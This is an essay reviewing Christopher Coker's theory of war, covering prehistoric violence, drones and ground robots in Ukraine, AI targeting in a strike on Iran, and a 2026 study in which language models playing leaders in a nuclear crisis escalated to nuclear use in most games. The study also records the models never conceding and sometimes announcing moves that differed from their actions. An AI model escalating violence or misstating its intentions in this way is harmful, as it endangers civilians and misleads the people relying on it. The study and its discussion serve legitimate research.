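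In his 2018 article, Coker had already granted the general point, since he thought people could talk themselves out of war by telling different stories. It is harder to say whether the new stories would work. Wyatt observes that a film can lead a young man to enlist even if its director meant it as a protest, because viewers take from it what they want. He describes a scene from Sergei Bondarchuk's *Waterloo* in which British cavalry charge in beautiful slow motion and the officer who led them dies in the mud. Some viewers will remember the beauty of the charge more than his death. On the other hand, the governments that kept soldiers away from Vereshchagin's pictures presumably thought the pictures would make them less willing to fight.

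Coker is less consistent about stories of the future. Discussing H. G. Wells, he writes that imagining the future "doesn't mean creating it". Van den Dungen cites the literary historian I. F. Clarke, who argued that tales of future war sometimes raised expectations that made the real war more violent. Coker's own theory should lead him to agree with Clarke, because if the *Iliad* can make young men want to imitate Achilles, a novel about the next war can presumably influence how people fight it.

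Beatrice Heuser's *War: A Genealogy of Western Ideas and Practices*, which Wyatt reviewed beside Coker's book, goes further than Coker in this direction. Heuser argues that Western ideas and practices of war have changed constantly over two thousand years. She warns that people who believe war is eternal will not risk giving up the structures that perpetuate it. Coker's claim that "we will never escape war" could do harm by encouraging people to keep those structures, even if he meant it only as a description.

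### How old is war?

Coker writes that war dates back hundreds of thousands of years. Swanson replies that this claim rests mostly on speculation about *Homo erectus* and on Coker's instincts, and points out that the book has no footnotes. He quotes Coker saying, after a survey of the dispute, that a non-expert has to "go with his gut". There is better evidence than speculation and instinct, but it doesn't settle how old war is.

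Some of the oldest evidence of violence between people comes from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley in what is now Sudan. Archaeologists excavated it in the 1960s, and many writers have cited it as the earliest known case of organised warfare. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, examined the bones of 61 people under a microscope. They found 106 marks that earlier researchers had missed, some with chips of stone still in the bone. Forty-one of the people had some kind of lesion, 38 had injuries from trauma, and 16 had injuries that had not healed before they died. Men and women were injured about equally, and one of the victims was a child of about four.

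About a quarter of the people with lesions had both healed and unhealed injuries, so they had survived one attack before suffering another. Crevecoeur and colleagues also found no excess of adolescents, who rarely die in normal times but would tend to be overrepresented after a single massacre. They concluded that the community had suffered repeated raids or ambushes, probably by other groups competing for land as the climate changed. The cemetery is at least 13,400 years old, so it is older than farming, but that is far short of hundreds of thousands of years, and these people may already have been partly settled.

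Evidence from more recent hunter-gatherers points the other way. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, counted 148 killings in the earliest good descriptions of 21 nomadic foraging societies, which they took from a standard sample that anthropologists use to compare cultures. Where the descriptions were clear about who killed whom, 55% of the cases involved one killer and one victim. Only 15% of all the killings involved people from different societies, and some of those victims were shipwrecked sailors or missionaries. Most of the killings were over personal matters such as jealousy, revenge or an insult. Three societies had no recorded killings, while the Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of the 148. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of these deaths were homicides, with a few feuds and a minority that could count as war.

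The economist Samuel Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied to Fry and Söderberg on the day their paper came out. He objected that the sample left out settled foragers, who were common in some rich environments long before farming and who sometimes fought a great deal. The sampled societies had also come under at least the formal authority of states, which had tried to stop their subjects from fighting each other. Bowles also disputed how Fry and Söderberg sorted killings by motive. If several members of one group kill a member of another, he argued, it makes no difference to evolution whether they did it for revenge or for land.

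Bowles measured the share of all deaths that came from conflict between groups, which averaged 14% across 23 archaeological and ethnographic estimates. The Tiwi, whom Fry and Söderberg treated as unusually violent, were below the average for the societies he studied. In Bowles's model, groups with more people willing to make sacrifices for each other tend to win, so even occasional fighting could help altruism to spread. This is a respectable scientific idea similar to Coker's claim that war would be impossible without sacrifice, although Bowles thinks "war" is not quite the right word for conflicts so long ago.

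Recent surveys fall between the two camps. Meijer (2024), in *The Origins of War*, reviewed the archaeology of prehistoric conflict across most of the world. He found that lethal violence goes back a long way in the human lineage, but that relations between groups varied widely by time and place, from cooperation to conflict. Glowacki, who counts any killing of outsiders by a coalition as war, thinks that both war and cooperation between groups probably go back at least to the beginnings of *Homo sapiens*. Fighting seems to have grown with farming. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (2023) finds that the scale and prevalence of violence changed dramatically in that period, although hostilities between groups were not new.

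So Coker's date could be right if war includes small raids, but it is an inference that goes much further back than the oldest skeletons. His statement that war is "common to every culture and every era" is harder to defend. In earlier work that Fry and Söderberg cite, Fry classed 62% of nomadic foraging societies as making no war.

Coker didn't need either claim. In his 2018 article, he said war began when people had nowhere left to flee, and this fits the evidence rather well. Fry and Söderberg list moving away among the ways nomadic foragers deal with conflict. The people of Jebel Sahaba lived in one of the few habitable stretches of a dry region and could not easily leave. If war began this way, it probably began at different times in different places, and fairly late in many of them.

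### Swanson's question about machines

The reviewers say very little about AI. Van den Dungen calls the last chapter the most interesting but doesn't discuss its argument about machines. Wyatt never mentions AI, though he comments on the book's long history of weapons. The Strategy Bridge review mentions AI in its opening sentence as the "Skynet" problem, after the computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns on the people who built it.

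In a single parenthesis, Swanson turns Coker's question of whether AI will take war out of human hands into an objection. If non-humans could make war inevitable, Swanson asks, why claim that our humanity makes it so? Coker explains the persistence of war by human passions and the human search for meaning, yet he takes seriously the idea that machines with neither might carry it on, which would mean that war does not need those passions.

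The simplest reply to Swanson is that Coker only asked whether AI would change war's human nature. According to Hurst, he concluded that war will probably remain "the human thing" well into the future. An autonomous weapon that picks its own targets is still used for people's reasons, so it doesn't contradict his thesis. Swanson's objection applies only to machines that have reasons of their own.

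Coker could respond to the case of machines that fight on their own account by separating how war starts from how it continues. Human nature might explain why war began, even if machines later kept it going without us. But this reply would oblige him to give up his iron rule that war might stop working only when human nature changes, because war would continue between the machines even if people became perfectly peaceful.

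Coker's idea that war serves itself suggests another way to resolve the problem. War might pass from people to machines, as a virus can pass from one species to another. This fits the 2018 article well, but it means that "the human thing" describes only war's present host. It also leaves a gap in the theory, because Coker says that war survives by exploiting passions and emotional needs. He doesn't say what it would exploit instead in a machine, perhaps a goal that other machines stood in the way of.

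Coker could instead deny that the machines would be waging war, as he does with chimpanzees. But that would make his claim that only humans wage war true only by definition. If two armies of robots fought over power stations for reasons of their own, the people living nearby would be in just as much danger whether or not the fighting counted as war.

Swanson's other remark, that the line about sacrifice doesn't describe drone pilots, may be a bigger problem for Coker because it doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. If Swanson is right, the line fits a war between machines even less. Coker's best answer is probably that the willingness to make sacrifices would still matter, because the side that ran out of machines first would have to decide whether to send people or give in.

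## Coker's last writings and the evidence since, 2022 to 2026

In his last writings, Coker still expected war to remain human for a long time, but he worried more about what machines would do to the humans. In the chapter *Thinking about the future of war*, he concludes that AI will "once again" change the character of war, but that many years will pass before it changes war's nature. To examine forecasts about AI and war, he asks what people mean by words like "revolutionary", how AI might alter the way people think, what science fiction can contribute, and what historians can learn from two thousand years of upgrades to soldiers' bodies and minds.

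In *Debating the Future of War*, an essay he sent to his publisher shortly before he died, Coker (2023) compared war to a virus that keeps producing variants. He repeated that war depends on people's willingness to sacrifice themselves, which he thought Ukraine showed very clearly. He wrote that the willingness to die, rather than to kill, makes war sacred to soldiers and civilians. He asked what people would sacrifice their lives for in the future, but did not answer.

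In the same essay, Coker argues that it is less dangerous for computers to think for people than for people to "begin to think like them". He had little evidence for this. He recalled fears that drone pilots would suffer "moral de-skilling" and conceded that it hadn't happened, but he expected people who worked closely with machines to adapt to them gradually. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a related but more hopeful argument that AI will matter to nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and risk.

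### Where Payne and Coker disagree

Kenneth Payne, who had praised *Why War?* when it came out, thinks AI will change war's nature. Payne (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that earlier weapons had changed the character of war but left strategy to "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds". He thought this was true even of nuclear weapons, because nuclear strategy was still about threats, bluffs and misreadings between people. AI systems don't make decisions the way people do, so he thought they might be more revolutionary than the atomic bomb.

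In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Payne divided the nature of war into two parts. The first is violence between groups of people, which involves emotion and chance, and he did not expect AI to change this for a long time. The second is decision-making. He expected machines to take over small tactical decisions first, such as how to fly a fighter aircraft, and thought they might later direct whole campaigns. He expected strategy to stay partly human for the rest of his lifetime, because it depends on questions that are difficult for machines to answer, such as how hard an enemy will fight. He said there would have to be a "firebreak" between the machines' decisions and the humans', but that nobody knew where.

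Payne and Coker both think that people will go on supplying war's passions and purposes, and neither expected machines with motives of their own any time soon. They disagree about whether war's nature includes human minds making the decisions. If a general let software run a campaign, Payne would say that war's nature had changed as well as its character, while Coker could say that only its character had changed, since people would still supply the reasons for fighting.

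This is partly a disagreement about the word "nature", but it also depends on two factual questions. One is whether earlier technology left human psychology unchanged. Coker thought weapons had always changed how their users thought. In his 2023 essay he says that Western powers with machine guns came to see people who resisted them as unreasonable. If he is right, AI is less of a break with the past than Payne believes.

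The other question is how faithfully machines will carry out people's intentions. Payne warned in a 2018 article that an AI might surprise its owners because they had specified its goal badly or it had developed subordinate goals of its own. If that happened in a war, the war might take a course that nobody had a reason for, even though people had reasons for starting it.

Coker's fear that people will come to think like computers also fits badly with his chapter's conclusion. If they did, the psychology behind their decisions would change even if they still approved every attack. By Payne's definition, that would change the nature of war, even if machines made no decisions. Under Coker's own iron rule, war might stop functioning if human nature changed, so he may have found a quicker route to that change than self-conscious machines.

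An essay in Military Strategy Magazine supports Coker's view. It argues that the human part of war stands out more clearly when AI handles the practical details, and that war is something people "cannot delegate". The second point is reasonable as a moral claim, but armies are already delegating parts of war to AI.

### Would fewer soldiers make war less human?

In *Ghost in the Machine* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), the US Army officer and historian Michael Ferguson takes up Coker's idea of post-human warfare. He starts with the Athenian ambassadors in Thucydides, who told the Spartans that fear, honour and interest explained their empire. He argues that machines have no interests except those people give them, so these three motives will drive unmanned wars as well.

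Like Scharre, Ferguson expects such wars to be harder to finish. He also expects them to be easier to start and just as bad for civilians. An enemy who can't reach soldiers will look for someone else to attack, such as the people who build the weapons. In July 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms manufacturer that supplied Ukraine. Ferguson calls this the "hollowed out" war that Coker feared. In *Warrior Geeks* (2013), Coker wrote that combat could stay humane only if some human space remained in it.

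Ferguson is less confident than Coker that human involvement keeps war humane. American commanders firebombed Tokyo without AI in March 1945, killing more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

His article is also an argument for a larger army, and many of his recent examples come from wars in which only one side had advanced drones. In Somalia, for instance, the United States carried out at least 108 air strikes between 2017 and 2019. Ukraine is a better test because both sides have large numbers of unmanned weapons.

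### Attacks without soldiers in Ukraine

Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line by February 2026. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, for the first time in the war. He said the Russians there had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the announcement mainly a publicity move. Zelensky didn't specify which operation he meant, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*.

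How often robots are used is better evidence. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone, over three times the earlier monthly average. These missions include carrying supplies and evacuating people as well as fighting. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the April attack a milestone, but predicts that robots will matter most in supporting infantry for the foreseeable future.

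Ukraine has kept trying to do more with ground robots. In September, large drones dropped some behind Russian lines (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*). In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian positions with no soldiers at all. Russian drones defeated them, but in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thought the defeat would matter little because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots.

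Unmanned weapons aren't necessarily autonomous. The machine-gun robot pictured in Udinmwen's report works by remote control, so a person still makes decisions, but from somewhere safer. The reasons for the war haven't changed. Ukrainians are defending their territory, as Edward Thomas thought he was when he picked up his handful of soil.

The robots do change who risks death. By Zelensky's account, the April attack endangered the defenders but no Ukrainian infantry. This somewhat weakens Coker's claim that war is impossible without people willing to sacrifice themselves. Ukraine is using robots partly because it is short of infantry, so machines are already replacing some of that sacrifice. Coker's claim stands as long as robots mainly support soldiers, but an army that could hold its line entirely with machines would be strong evidence against it.

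Robots may also affect future wars. In Coker's theory, people who die in a war become examples for those who fight the next one. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes someone saying "we don't need to feel for them". People are unlikely to enlist in memory of a robot, so if most of the losses were machines, war would lose one of the ways it perpetuates itself.

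### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raises harder questions about who decides. Palantir's Maven system uses AI to help military staff find and select targets. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

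The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

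"A human makes the final decision" could describe very different situations. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this rate doesn't prove that they rushed, but it makes the time they had for each target important. If an officer studied an old image carefully and mistook the school for a military building, that was a familiar human mistake, like the *Vincennes* crew's in 1988. If the officer approved the target mainly because it was on the system's list, then the machine had in practice made much of the decision. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to what happened.

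Neither case contradicts Coker's view of war's nature, because governments started this war for their own reasons and Maven had none. The second case would support Payne's view that AI changes the decision-making part of war's nature. It would also show that Coker's "right" to be killed only by a fellow human gives little protection, because a hurried click would satisfy it. The people in danger were civilians, as Ferguson had predicted, though civilians died in earlier air wars too.

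### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In Ukraine and Iran, people could in principle overrule the machines. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined what happens when nobody does. He had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

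On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" turned a chosen action into a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate choice.

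At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The models differed, as these shares of each model's games show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
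| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated the move it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this effect.

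There are good reasons not to treat these rates as forecasts. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Payne modelled the two states on the Cold War superpowers and gave their leaders personalities, making one dramatic and fond of risk. He had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All three models now have successors.

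In these games the models made all the decisions, but nobody could die and the reasons for fighting came from Payne's scenarios. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of how machines might make decisions in a war, but none of whether they would want one.

People may also escalate because of machines. In his Carnegie Council interview, Payne described a RAND war game in which human players had to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems. He recalled that the players escalated quickly because each side assumed the other's machines would be more likely to escalate. AI could affect human decisions in this way before it makes any important decisions itself.

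### Were the models copying people?

Payne's paper doesn't cite Coker, but its results provide some evidence about his fear that machines would copy people.

The best support comes from two nuclear specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026), who found it unsurprising in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models escalated, given their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials tend to discuss their doubts in private. Many of those doubts would therefore be missing from the training data of a model trained on public writing.

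If Panda and Reddie are right, the models were copying what people write about nuclear war rather than what people have done. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the models used them in nearly every game. This differs slightly from what Coker feared, but it fits his view that stories keep war going. Like him, Panda and Reddie put some hope in different stories, and they want strategists to write more about de-escalation, partly because future models will be trained on it.

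Payne offers another explanation, that the models lack human fear. Fear influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on horror at the bombing of Hiroshima. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) noted that the models expressed little horror even when reminded how devastating nuclear war would be. If Payne is right, the models have copied people incompletely, learning the arguments for escalation without the dread that holds leaders back. This would support Payne's older view that machines decide without human psychology.

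Both explanations could be partly true, and the rules of the game may also account for much of the escalation. Researchers could separate these causes by giving human experts the same game, changing the rules so that escalation no longer gains territory, and training a model on more writing about restraint. If the model escalated much less after this training, that would be good evidence for the copying explanation.
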